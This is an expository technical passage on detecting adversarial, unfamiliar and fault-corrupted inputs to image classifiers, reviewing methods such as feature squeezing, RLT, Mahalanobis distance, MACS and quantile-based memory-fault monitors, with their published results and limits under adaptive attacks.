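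Linearity is a less certain explanation for why deep networks have adversarial inputs. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted". In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) divided straight lines through the input space into the exact pieces on which a network is linear. They rejected the explanation's core assumption for several networks, and found that networks trained to resist attacks were closer to linear than ordinary ones. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports no consensus on the cause. The arithmetic for linear models is still correct, and FGSM's success means that a linear approximation is often good enough to cause an error.

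Adversarial inputs can produce confident wrong predictions because an attack that maximizes the loss continues after the predicted class changes. The loss keeps rising as the wrong class's lead grows. Suppose a network has two classes, the correct class's logit is 3 higher, and the permitted changes to the image can shift the gap by 10. The network starts with 95% confidence in the correct class and ends with 99.9% confidence in the wrong one, which now leads by 7. A monitor that flags low confidence would be more likely to accept the altered image than the original.

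### Simplifying the input

One family of detectors simplifies the image, runs the network again and checks whether the answer changes. This assumes that a disturbance depends on fine detail, while the real content of the picture does not. Feature squeezing, a well-known example, lowers the precision of the pixel values or smooths the image. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) note in *A Few Large Shifts* that such detectors need little computation and work with any model, but that coarse simplification can also change the answers for clean images, which raises the false-positive rate.

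Rounding doesn't always remove a small change. Suppose a detector reduces 256 brightness levels to eight, spaced about 36 apart. If an attacker moves a pixel from 100 to 108, both values round to 109 and the change disappears. But if the attacker moves a pixel from 88 to 96, the rounded value jumps from 73 to 109. When pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 8 disappears about 78% of the time and grows to about 36 the other 22%, so the average change is still 8. In the linear model above, the rounded image would keep nearly all of the 0.96 shift. Rounding should work better on handwritten digits, where almost every pixel is close to black or white, and in deep networks where the attack depends on an exact pattern.

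A detector can also examine the image alone, without using the network's response. In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust re-saved satellite images as JPEGs and measured how much the images changed. They combined this measurement with statistics on texture, brightness and fine detail, and trained a classifier for each of ten alterations to tell altered images from clean ones. The AUROC rounded to 1.000 for all ten. Statistics on the ship-finding model's outputs and running time gave AUROCs of 0.89 for PGD and 0.71 for FGSM. Readings of the computer's temperature, power use and load did no better than chance.

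These conditions are close to ideal for a detector. Each classifier was trained on the same alteration it was tested on, and none of the attacks was designed to avoid detection. Only FGSM and PGD used the model to calculate their changes. The other eight alterations were blur, noise and colour inversion at two strengths each, and the image statistics detected blur as reliably as PGD. An alarm therefore means that the image has been altered, but the cause could be a dirty lens rather than an attack.

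### Rebuilding the input

A reconstruction detector relies on a model that has learned to rebuild normal inputs, and assumes that it will rebuild altered ones badly. If r(x) is the rebuilt version of an image x with n pixel values, the usual score is

(1/n) × Σ_i (x_i − r(x)_i)²

Small disturbances are hard to find this way. Even if the model left the whole disturbance out of the rebuilt image, a change of 8/255 per value would add only about 0.001 to the score. The scores of a plain sky and a detailed forest could easily differ by more. If the model rebuilt the disturbance too, the score would not rise at all.

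The autoencoder that Vacanti and Van Looveren used, described in the previous section, avoids this problem by comparing predictions before and after rebuilding. Yun and colleagues rebuild activations instead of pixels, because a tiny disturbance in the image can become large inside the network.

### Inconsistency between layers

Yun and colleagues assume that an adversarial disturbance does not grow evenly through the network but jumps at a few layers. Let z_k(x) be the activations of layer k and D_k their number. The average squared shift that a disturbance δ causes in that layer is

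s_k = ‖z_k(x + δ) − z_k(x)‖² / D_k

The assumption is that s_{k+1} is much larger than s_k at a few layers and about the same size at the rest. A monitor can't calculate these shifts because it receives only the altered image, so Yun and colleagues use two indirect tests.

**Recovery Testing (RT)** uses small networks trained on clean images to rebuild the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer before the logits. On a clean image the rebuilt and actual activations should agree. If a disturbance has caused a jump in between, they should not. With e_k as the squared error at layer k and K as the number of layers compared, the score is

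RT = (log K − H(softmax(e))) × log(mean of e)

where H is the entropy. The first factor is zero when the errors are equal and grows when one layer has most of the error. The second measures the size of the errors. For example, errors of 2, 2 and 2 in three layers give a score of 0, while errors of 2, 2 and 6 give about 1.1. Errors of 6, 6 and 6 also give 0, so the score responds to uneven errors and not to large ones as such.

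**Logit-layer Testing (LT)** covers attacks that change little before the logits. It applies up to six slight transformations to the image, which training has adjusted so that clean images keep their predictions while their activations change. For each transformation, the score is

LT = log(H × Δℓ / Δz)

H is the entropy of the original softmax probabilities, and Δz is the average squared change in the activations. Δℓ measures how far the transformed image's probabilities are from complete certainty in the original class. The detector averages the scores over the transformations.

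Suppose two images both start with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the transformation gives both a Δz of 2. If the clean image's probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, Δℓ is 0.02 and the score is about −6.2. If the adversarial image's probabilities become 0.4 and 0.6, Δℓ is 0.72 and the score is higher, at −2.6. Like feature squeezing, this method tests whether the prediction stays the same after a small change to the input, but it also accounts for how much the change disturbed the network.

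To compute the combined score, RLT, the detector first puts RT and LT on a common scale. It finds each score's percentile among clean images and replaces the score with the standard normal value at that percentile. It then squares the two values and adds them. An image at the 97.5th percentile on RT and the median on LT gets 1.96² + 0², or 3.84. If the two scores were independent on clean images, a 5% false-positive rate would require a threshold of 5.99, so the detector would accept this image. Squaring also makes an unusually low score count as much as an unusually high one.

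The first tests used attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector. BEYOND is an earlier detector that uses a separate large network to compare an image with altered copies. The table gives the detection AUROC on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 classifier. Carlini-Wagner is an attack that searches for a small disturbance, AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, and Square is an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs.

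| Attack | RT | LT | RLT | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| PGD | 0.969 | 0.986 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Carlini-Wagner | >0.999 | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| AutoAttack | >0.999 | 0.996 | >0.999 | 0.992 |
| Square | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.960 | 0.993 |

RLT scored above 0.99 against every attack except Square. On ImageNet it scored 0.976 against FGSM and over 0.999 against PGD, but only 0.912 against Carlini-Wagner, where RT and LT each did better alone. RLT adds 2.59 million parameters, about 1.5 times as many as the small classifier it protects, compared with about 12 times for BEYOND.

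The rebuilding errors only partly support the assumption. Some attacks caused sharp peaks at particular layers, but PGD and Square produced smoother curves, closer to those of clean images. Yun and colleagues conclude that these two mainly affect the logits. But any attack that changes the prediction must change the logits, so allowing the jump there makes the assumption hard to disprove. They acknowledge that an attack could also disturb many layers and the logits together, and leave testing this for later work.

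They then tested an adaptive attack, one made with knowledge of both the classifier and the detector, and measured robust accuracy, the share of images on which the attack failed. With changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value and a false-positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy was 75.4% for RLT and 88.4% for BEYOND. With changes of up to 8/255, it was 33.7% for RLT, 13.8% for BEYOND and zero for four older detectors. These larger changes therefore let the attack succeed against RLT on about two thirds of images, although RLT's AUROC against ordinary attacks was above 0.99.

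Even 33.7% is probably too high, because two simpler versions of the attack reduced robust accuracy to about 17%. Yun and colleagues treat this as support for combining the two scores, but a real attacker would use whichever version worked best. About 17% is therefore the better estimate, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

### Naming the attack

Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning*, made an early attempt to identify which kind of attack had produced an image. Their system, DeClaW, standardizes the values entering one layer by subtracting each value's normal mean and dividing by its normal standard deviation. It summarizes the results in 176 numbers, such as the number of values in the lower tail. No single number separates all the attacks, so a small second network uses all 176 to classify the image as clean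 or as the product of one of the attacks it was trained on.

The test used CIFAR-10 images and 11 attack methods. When used only to detect attacks, DeClaW flagged 96% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 7% of the clean ones.

DeClaW classified attacks with 93.5% accuracy, but only after Manohar-Alers and colleagues merged the methods it confused most often, leaving six groups. One group contained six of the 11 methods, including Carlini-Wagner and Square. DeClaW could separate PGD from that group almost perfectly, but it couldn't reliably name the methods inside it.

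This is useful evidence that different causes can leave different traces in the activations. It is still far from attribution in the broader sense, because every abnormal image in the test came from an attack. DeClaW has no class for fog or a flipped weight, so it would have to classify an error from either one as clean or as an attack.

Manohar-Alers and colleagues did not test DeClaW against attackers who knew about it. They argue that a company could run it in secret, and that rebuilding it would require the training data and full access to the classifier.

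### Attackers who know the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers and found that adaptive attacks could evade all of them. They concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial images were not intrinsic. A detector may have learned to recognize traces left by the usual attack programs, but other images that fool the classifier lack those traces.

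Some of the detectors did work against attackers who were unaware of them. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017), which proposes another detector that simplifies the input, reports that five were effective in that setting.

Later evaluations had similar results for defences in general, including ones that try to classify attacked images correctly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that researchers circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference, and then all thirteen in a study of defences from 2018 to 2020. Adversarial training has held up better, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on clean inputs and does not protect against other kinds of disturbance.

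*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) shows that the problem persists. It attacked four simple detectors on three image sets, with changes of up to 8/255. The detectors used softmax confidence, energy, a form of Mahalanobis distance (explained in the next section) and a classifier trained on activations, with thresholds that flagged about 5% of clean images. They missed 97% to 100% of the successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for confidence was 0.027, far below chance, because attacked images almost always received higher confidence than clean ones.

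Their own detector is a second network, the verifier. It starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on images made to fool both networks, learning to output the original labels. Its score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the class the classifier predicts. If the classifier predicts "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.15, the score is 0.85.

The verifier did much better than the other four, but 57% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 still got past it, as did 51% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Nearly all the benefit came from training on attacks aimed at the verifier itself. In a test without that training, 99.8% of the attacks got through.

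The results differed when the limit applied to the total length of the disturbance, ‖δ‖, instead of the change to each value. With a maximum length of 3.0, 96% of the attacks got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 but only 38% on STL-10. Part of the difference may come from image size. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, so a limit of 3.0 allows larger disturbances than those used to train the verifier. In a 96 × 96-pixel photograph, the original size in STL-10, the same change gives a length of 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is stricter.

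### Why robust detection is hard

Detecting an altered image seems easier than classifying it correctly, since the detector only has to refuse an answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. He calls a detector robust on an image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts the clean image x and classifies it correctly.
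- It either rejects or correctly classifies *every* image within distance ε of x.

A robust classifier has to classify every image within the distance correctly and may not reject any. Tramèr's theorem turns a detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the possibly altered image x̂. If it accepts, return its answer.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the answer for that image.

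Suppose the attacker has moved x̂ at most ε/2 from the clean image x. The search must succeed, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. The search might find a different image, x′, but x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂ and therefore at most ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance, so any answer it gives for x′ must be correct.

The idea comes from error-correcting codes. If valid messages are far enough apart for a receiver to detect a certain number of errors, the receiver can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message. The memory code described earlier, which detects two flipped bits and corrects one, has the same ratio.

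The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε if the detector rejects any image that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. But this detector also rejects clean images that lie close to a class boundary.

Neither construction is practical, because no known method can efficiently search every image in such a region. Tramèr instead proposes using the theorem to check published claims. The classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and there is evidence that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. A claim that a detector reaches 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a claim that a classifier reaches 90% at 4/255. At the time, the best such classifier on CIFAR-10 trained without extra data reached about 79%.

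Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. The claim for one CIFAR-10 detector was 75% accuracy under attack at a disturbance length of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that length. The published results for feature squeezing on ImageNet implied 67%, compared with 54% for the best classifier. One claim for handwritten digits covered disturbances longer than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

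The theorem does not prove that these claims are false, since one of the detectors might have been a breakthrough. But they are more likely to be false, because most of the papers tested only a fixed set of attacks. Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255.

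The word "every" in the definition makes this a theorem about the worst case. If one image within the distance gets past the detector with a wrong answer, x counts as a failure, however many other disturbances the detector would catch. An AUROC measured on images from five attack programs is an average over the images those programs produce. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC without contradicting the theorem, but that result does not show that it protects against all attacks.

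Such a detector may still be useful against an attacker who doesn't know about it. That attacker has no reason to search for the rare disturbances that would get past it, so the images are likely to resemble those in ordinary tests, where several detectors work well. How long the detector remains useful depends on what the attacker can learn. Keeping its details secret is not a complete defence, since Carlini and Wagner report that their attacks also succeeded without full access to the system.

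## One score for unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

An operator doesn't know in advance whether the next bad picture will show a new class or come from an attacker. If a separate detector runs for each, their false alarms add up. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a single score for both, based on how far an input's activations lie from those of the training images. They knew of no earlier detector that worked well on both kinds of input.

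### Distance to the nearest class

Let f(x) be the activations of one layer, for example the last one before the logits. Before deployment, the developer runs the training images through the network and calculates the mean activations μ_c for each class c. The developer also calculates one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes together. It records how much each activation varies around its class mean, and which activations tend to vary together. The score is

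M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The expression is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of normal variation. The maximum selects the nearest class, and the detector flags the input if M(x) is below a threshold.

For example, suppose a layer has only two independent activations, with variances of 1 and 0.01, and the nearest class mean is (0, 0). The squared distance of a point (a, b) is then a²/1 + b²/0.01, which is 9 for the point (3, 0) and 101 for the point (1, 1). The point (3, 0) is further away in ordinary distance, at 3 compared with 1.4, but the second activation has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a value of 1 is ten standard deviations from the mean. If the activations follow a normal distribution, about 1.1% of ordinary images have a squared distance of 9 or more, and practically none reach 101.

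This score can catch inputs that confidence misses. High confidence means that the activations are far from the boundary between two classes. A frog's activations can be far on the "cat" side of that boundary and still be far from any cat's activations.

Lee and colleagues justify the normal distribution with a known result. If each class forms a normally distributed cluster and all the clusters share one covariance, the class probabilities follow the softmax formula exactly. They infer that the activations of a softmax network might have this shape, but the result doesn't prove it because other shapes can lead to the same formula. As a check, they classified images by the nearest class mean and got about the same accuracy as the network.

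The score depends on the nearest class, even when that class is wrong. If the network mistakes a bear for an ape, the bear's activations may be close to the ape mean, so its score looks normal. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* on two CIFAR-100 networks, VGG16 and a vision transformer (ViT). The single-layer Mahalanobis score detected misclassified familiar images with an AUROC of 0.46 on VGG16 and 0.72 on the ViT, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for softmax confidence. An attacker can also move an input's activations toward a class mean, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far's attacks evaded a form of this detector almost every time.

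### Combining the layers

Some inputs look more unusual in an early layer than in the last one, so Lee and colleagues calculate a score M_ℓ for each layer ℓ, with its own means and covariance, and add them up with weights:

Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x)

A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each feature, so the method first averages each grid into a single number. Like ODIN, it also shifts the pixels slightly before scoring, but in the direction that brings the activations closer to the nearest class.

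They tested the parts separately on a CIFAR-10 network, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The plain score caught 54.5% of the house numbers. Adding the pixel shift raised this to 92.3%, combining layers without the shift gave 91.5%, and using both gave 96.4%. Softmax confidence caught 32.5% and ODIN 86.6%. Much of the method's success therefore comes from the additions, which need tuning.

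The developer sets the weights α_ℓ by training a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate normal examples from abnormal ones. In the main experiments on unfamiliar images, the abnormal examples came from the same collection as the test images. Because an operator may not have such examples, Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning with FGSM images. Capelli and colleagues later ran a similar comparison, tuning on a different set of unfamiliar images or on the other attacks. The table gives the AUROC for some of the results. BIM and DeepFool are further attacks, and BIM works much like PGD.

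| Network and familiar data | Anomalies in the test | Tuned on the same kind | Tuned on another kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.982 | 0.823 (FGSM) |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.980 | 0.979 (FGSM) |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 (FGSM) |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.958 | 0.939 (FGSM) |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | Places | 0.99 | 0.99 (house numbers) |
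| ViT, CIFAR-100 | Places | 0.99 | 0.03 (house numbers) |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | PGD | 0.98 | 0.98 (BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool together) |

Using the wrong examples can make no difference or ruin the detector, and an operator can't tell which will happen without the right examples. An AUROC of 0.03 means that photographs of places almost always scored as more normal than familiar images. On the same ViT, the single-layer score, which needs no such weights, reached an AUROC of 0.97 on places.

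Negative weights are a likely explanation. Suppose familiar images typically score −10 in each of two layers, house numbers score −4 and −30, and places score −40 and −12. Training on house numbers could produce weights of −1 and 1, because house numbers are unusually close to a class mean in the first layer. Familiar images then get a combined score of 0 and house numbers get −26, so the detector correctly separates the two. But places get 40 − 12 = 28, so the detector rates them as more normal than familiar images.

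### Results in later benchmarks

In 2018 the tuned method beat ODIN on every pair of familiar and unfamiliar data sets that Lee and colleagues tried. Later comparisons were much less favourable. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, with ImageNet as the familiar data, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.554 on near images and 0.743 on far ones, while plain softmax confidence had 0.760 and 0.852. The Mahalanobis score was also lower than confidence on CIFAR-100 (0.587 and 0.694, against 0.803 and 0.778) and, by a smaller margin, on CIFAR-10.

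*Mahalanobis++* (2025) recovers much of the performance with a small change. It divides each input's activations by their overall length before calculating the means, the covariance and the distance. Activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only their direction matters. In tests with three pretrained ImageNet networks and five sets of unfamiliar images, it performed best on average. The earlier failures therefore seem to come at least partly from how activation lengths vary, and they don't rule out distance as a signal.

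Using several layers can matter even more. On one collection of medical images in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), the multi-layer version had an average AUROC of 0.918 on near images, compared with 0.632 for the single-layer version. That average combines scores above 0.98 on five of the seven near sets with scores below 0.75 on the other two. The multi-layer version also reached 0.992 on images from the familiar population under changed conditions, though a network may still classify those images correctly.

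### Detectors fitted to normal data

Several later methods try to detect all the input-side failures without tuning on examples of them. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) built a framework with interchangeable parts for this and tested it against an adaptive attack on the internal layers.

*A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaces the class means and covariance with spheres. For each class, it fits one small sphere around most of the training images' activations in an early layer and another around most of their logits. When the network predicts a class, the detector checks the input against that class's two spheres, rescales the two results to a common range and averages them. Each class has its own threshold, set to accept 95% of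 its familiar images.

They tested classifiers of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images and house numbers against unfamiliar images, attacks and noise. The noise included "fooling images", meaningless patterns that another program had evolved until the network classified them with over 99.9% confidence. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the detector's AUROC on fooling images was 0.997, compared with 0.728 for softmax confidence. Attacks were harder to detect, and with the same network the detector caught only 38% of Carlini-Wagner images.

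Zhao and colleagues fitted the spheres to clean images only, but anomalies still influenced the design. They chose the early layer using a mixed set of unfamiliar images, and a preliminary experiment on the test anomalies showed that equal weights were close to the best choice.

Capelli and colleagues avoid this. Their method, MACS (Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring), checks whether the layers lead towards the predicted class in the usual way:

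1. It compresses the activations entering each selected layer to a short list of numbers.
2. It assigns this list to clusters found in the training data. If 70% of the training images in a cluster were cats, belonging to that cluster counts as 70% evidence for "cat".
3. It collects the resulting class probabilities from all the layers in a table, called the classification map.
4. It compares this map with the typical map for the predicted class, which comes from training images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence.

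The score is the cosine similarity between the two maps, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose there are two classes and two layers, and the typical map for "cat" has cat probabilities of 0.6 in the first layer and 0.9 in the second. An image with cat probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 scores 0.99. Another image that the network also classifies as a cat, but with cat probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, scores 0.60.

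MACS needs only the familiar training data, and the researchers chose its settings by how well each layer's probabilities matched the true labels. On CIFAR-100, it was slightly worse than softmax confidence at finding misclassified familiar images but much better at detecting PGD attacks, with an AUROC of 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.87 on the ViT. Softmax confidence scored 0.50 and 0.55, because PGD produces confident errors. The extra computation took 2.8 times as long as running VGG16 and about as long as running the ViT.

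Capelli and colleagues also ran a test closer to real use, with a single threshold for every kind of failure, set to accept 95% of correct predictions on familiar images. On VGG16, MACS still accepted 60% of the bad inputs on average. It accepted 63% of misclassified images, about 45% of unfamiliar ones and 73% of PGD images. On the ViT, the average was 53%. Softmax confidence accepted 63% on VGG16 and 60% on the ViT, so MACS was slightly better on the first and moderately better on the second. These averages may overstate the risk because they include mildly distorted images, some of which the network probably classified correctly.

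### Detectors trained on known failures

Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, take the opposite approach and train on examples of every failure. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, they collect 2,048 activations from the last hidden layer and the ten softmax probabilities, sorted by size. A linear support vector machine (SVM) computes one score as a weighted sum of these 2,058 numbers. The training and test data consist of correct predictions and four kinds of error: misclassified, distorted, unfamiliar and adversarial images. An altered image counts as an error only if the network got it wrong, which fits Guérin and colleagues' definition of model scope.

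One SVM for all four kinds had an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.925 for confidence. The difference was much larger for images with a confidence above 0.99999, excluding PGD, where the SVM had an AUROC of 0.922 and confidence had 0.513.

PGD images were hard for the combined SVM to group with the other errors using one linear rule, because they had higher confidence than correct predictions while the other errors tended to have lower confidence. Gorbett and Blanchard suggest a separate SVM for PGD, which worked well when they trained one.

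They also trained the detector with each kind of error left out in turn. The AUROC for FGSM fell from 0.999 to 0.822 when the training data contained no FGSM images. For distorted images it fell from 0.998 to 0.952, and for house numbers from 1.0 to 0.987. The detector can recognize some kinds of failure absent from its training data, but its results on known kinds overstate how well it detects new ones.

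A more recent method looks for signs of failure in the frequencies of a network's activations. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) treats the activations at five points in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 as signals. The detector uses a short-time Fourier transform, which measures the strength of each frequency in successive stretches of a signal. It also uses wavelets, which measure variation at several scales, and statistics such as the mean and variance. A small network takes the resulting 112 numbers from each point in order and outputs a probability of failure.

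The central idea is that errors cause larger changes in frequency between layers. With A_k as the activations at point k and F as the Fourier transform, the "spectral drift" is

D_k = ‖F(A_k) − F(A_{k+1})‖

The mean drift was 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for correct ones, with standard deviations of about 1. With 10,000 images, this difference is statistically significant but very small. If both groups follow normal distributions, drift alone would have an AUROC of about 0.54.

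The full detector's results depended heavily on the random starting point of training. Three runs gave AUROCs of 0.500, 0.909 and 0.962. Removing the Fourier transform from the second run's design raised its AUROC to 0.958, so frequencies may contribute little to the successful runs. A trial on the smaller ResNet-18 gave an AUROC of 0.519.

Arunan J reports an AUROC of 0.505 for softmax confidence on misclassified CIFAR-10 images, while Gorbett and Blanchard got 0.930 with the same type of network. Training errors and test errors both came from the validation set, so some images may have been used for both. The detector also trained on shifted and adversarial images, but the test contained only natural misclassifications, so the results don't show that it works on all three.

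The table compares the four methods by AUROC. The networks and data sets differ, so the rows don't rank the methods.

| Method | Misclassified | Unfamiliar | Adversarial | Anomalies used to build the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (ResNet, CIFAR-10) | Not tested | 0.970–0.993 | 0.837–>0.999 | Unfamiliar images, to choose a layer |
| Capelli and colleagues (ViT, CIFAR-100) | 0.87 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.85–0.95 | None |
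| Gorbett and Blanchard (ResNet-50, CIFAR-10) | 0.939 | 0.970–1.0 | 0.980–1.0 | The same kind as in each test |
| Arunan J (ResNet-50, CIFAR-10) | 0.500–0.962 | Not tested | Not tested | Misclassified, shifted and adversarial images |

### Equal scores from different causes

All these detectors reduce an inference to one number, which limits what an operator can learn about the cause. In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 0.01, the point (1, 1) had a squared distance of 101, mostly because of its second activation. The point (10.05, 0) has the same squared distance because of its first. Suppose that fog tends to change the first activation and adversarial attacks tend to change the second. The two activations would then easily distinguish fog from an attack, but no rule based only on the distance could, because the squared distance is 101 in both cases.

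A score can still contain *some* information about the cause if different causes tend to produce different scores. By Bayes' rule, for a score s,

P(cause | s) ∝ p(s | cause) × P(cause)

If fog and attacks are equally likely to produce a score of 101, that score doesn't change the odds between them. If fog is also 50 times as common as attacks, the best guess is always fog, which is wrong for every attack. If attacks are instead ten times as likely as fog to produce that score, the odds in favour of fog drop from 50:1 to 5:1, which is informative but still far from enough to identify the cause.

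Gorbett and Blanchard tried to tell pairs of error types apart by softmax confidence alone. The AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.68, close to chance. A linear SVM that used all 2,058 numbers and was trained on labelled examples of both types reached 0.935 to 1.0, including 0.981 for separating FGSM images from distorted ones. The activations therefore contained more information than softmax confidence about what caused an error.

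The perfect results deserve some doubt. The SVM separated misclassified ordinary images from distorted ones with an AUROC of 1.0, even though the mildest distortions hardly change a picture. It may have learned differences in how researchers prepared the two collections. The distorted set also contains 75 versions of each photograph, so versions of the same photograph could end up in both the training and test data unless the data were split by photograph.

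Identifying the cause therefore requires at least one more measurement that differs between the causes. Sometimes the detector already calculates it. Zhao and colleagues found that their early-layer score alone worked reasonably well on unfamiliar images and noise, while the logit score alone worked reasonably well on a few of the attacks. Averaging the two scores hides this difference, because 0.2 and 0.8 give the same result as 0.8 and 0.2. Reporting both would require no extra computation and give the operator a first hint about the cause.

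To diagnose the cause from such measurements, the developer also needs labelled examples of each cause, or a good reason to expect each cause to produce a particular pattern. The output would have to give a separate probability for each cause and for "none of these", an option that DeClaW, the attack classifier in the previous section, lacks.

None of these experiments included a damaged network. A huge weight can push the activations far from every class mean and produce an extreme Mahalanobis distance, as a strange picture might. Checking the hash and the stored test images described earlier can help distinguish the two causes, because the results don't depend on the current input.

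## Telling memory faults from altered inputs

Memory faults and altered inputs usually change a network's activations in different ways, though both can push them equally far from normal. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) use this difference to identify the source of an error in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*. A harmful memory fault typically makes a few activations very large, which they call a peak shift. Noise, blur or low contrast moves many activations slightly, which they call a bulk shift.

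Quantiles can distinguish memory faults from altered inputs, which a single distance score mixes together. One very large value changes a set's maximum but hardly affects its median. If every number rises a little, the median may leave its normal range while the maximum stays within its own.

### From feature maps to a diagnosis

A feature map is the grid of activations that a convolutional layer produces for one feature, or channel. The monitor processes a layer in four steps:

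1. It adds up all the activations in each feature map. A layer with 256 channels gives 256 sums.
2. It sorts the sums and reads off 11 quantiles, which are the minimum, the 10th percentile, the 20th and so on up to the maximum.
3. It compares each quantile with the smallest and largest values that the same quantile took on clean images. These bounds come from a random fifth of the training images.
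4. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no comparisons learned from labelled examples, uses the results from all monitored layers to output "normal" or a type of fault.

For a quantile q with clean bounds q_min and q_max, the comparison in the third step is

½ × (1 + tanh((q − q_max) / |q_max|)) if q ≥ q_min

½ × (1 + tanh((q_min − q) / |q_min|)) if q < q_min

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Values above 0.5 mean that the quantile is outside its clean bounds.

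The invented example below uses a layer with ten channels. On clean images, the median of the ten sums is between 5 and 8, and the maximum is between 10 and 15.

| Case | Ten channel sums | Median | Maximum | Median after step 3 | Maximum after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 | 6.5 | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Noisy image | 4, 5, 6, 8, 8, 10, 10, 12, 12, 14 | 9 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
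| Memory fault | 2, 3, 5000, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 | 7.5 | 5,000 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

Noise has raised every channel by 2 or 3, so the median is too high but the maximum is still normal. The memory fault has changed only the third channel, so the median stays within its bounds. A decision tree with two tests can separate the three cases. If the maximum scores above 0.9, the tree reports a memory fault. Otherwise, it reports an altered input if the median scores above 0.5, and a normal inference if not.

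An engineer can read such a tree to see why it raised an alarm, and Geissler and colleagues chose it partly for that reason. The tree was also more accurate than the small neural networks they tried. For Yolo, one of the networks described below, it identified the exact type of fault with 97.3% precision, compared with 86.0% for a simple neural classifier and 91.7% for one with three extra layers.

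The compression in the first two steps loses some information. If a disturbance raises some activations in a feature map and lowers others by the same total, the sum doesn't change. Geissler and colleagues point out that rotation doesn't change sums or quantiles either. This is strictly true only of a rotated feature map. Rotating the photograph can change the sums, because many of a network's filters respond to edges in one particular direction.

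### Why two layers can be enough

Yolo has 75 convolutional layers, so monitoring all of them gives 825 quantiles. Geissler and colleagues ranked the quantiles by how much each contributed to the tree's decisions, then retrained the tree with only the best one, the best two and so on. They accepted the smallest version that kept at least 95% of the full tree's precision and recall. To find alternatives, they removed the chosen quantiles and repeated the search. Two quantiles from two layers were enough for every network except AlexNet, which needed four from three layers.

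One of the monitored layers usually has to be near the end of the network. A memory fault can occur in any layer and doesn't affect the layers before it, so monitoring only early layers would miss every later fault. Monitoring a late layer can also reveal most earlier faults, because each channel in a convolutional layer normally combines all the channels of the previous layer. One enormous value therefore soon affects the other channels, and a peak shift in one layer can become a large shift in most quantiles a few layers later.

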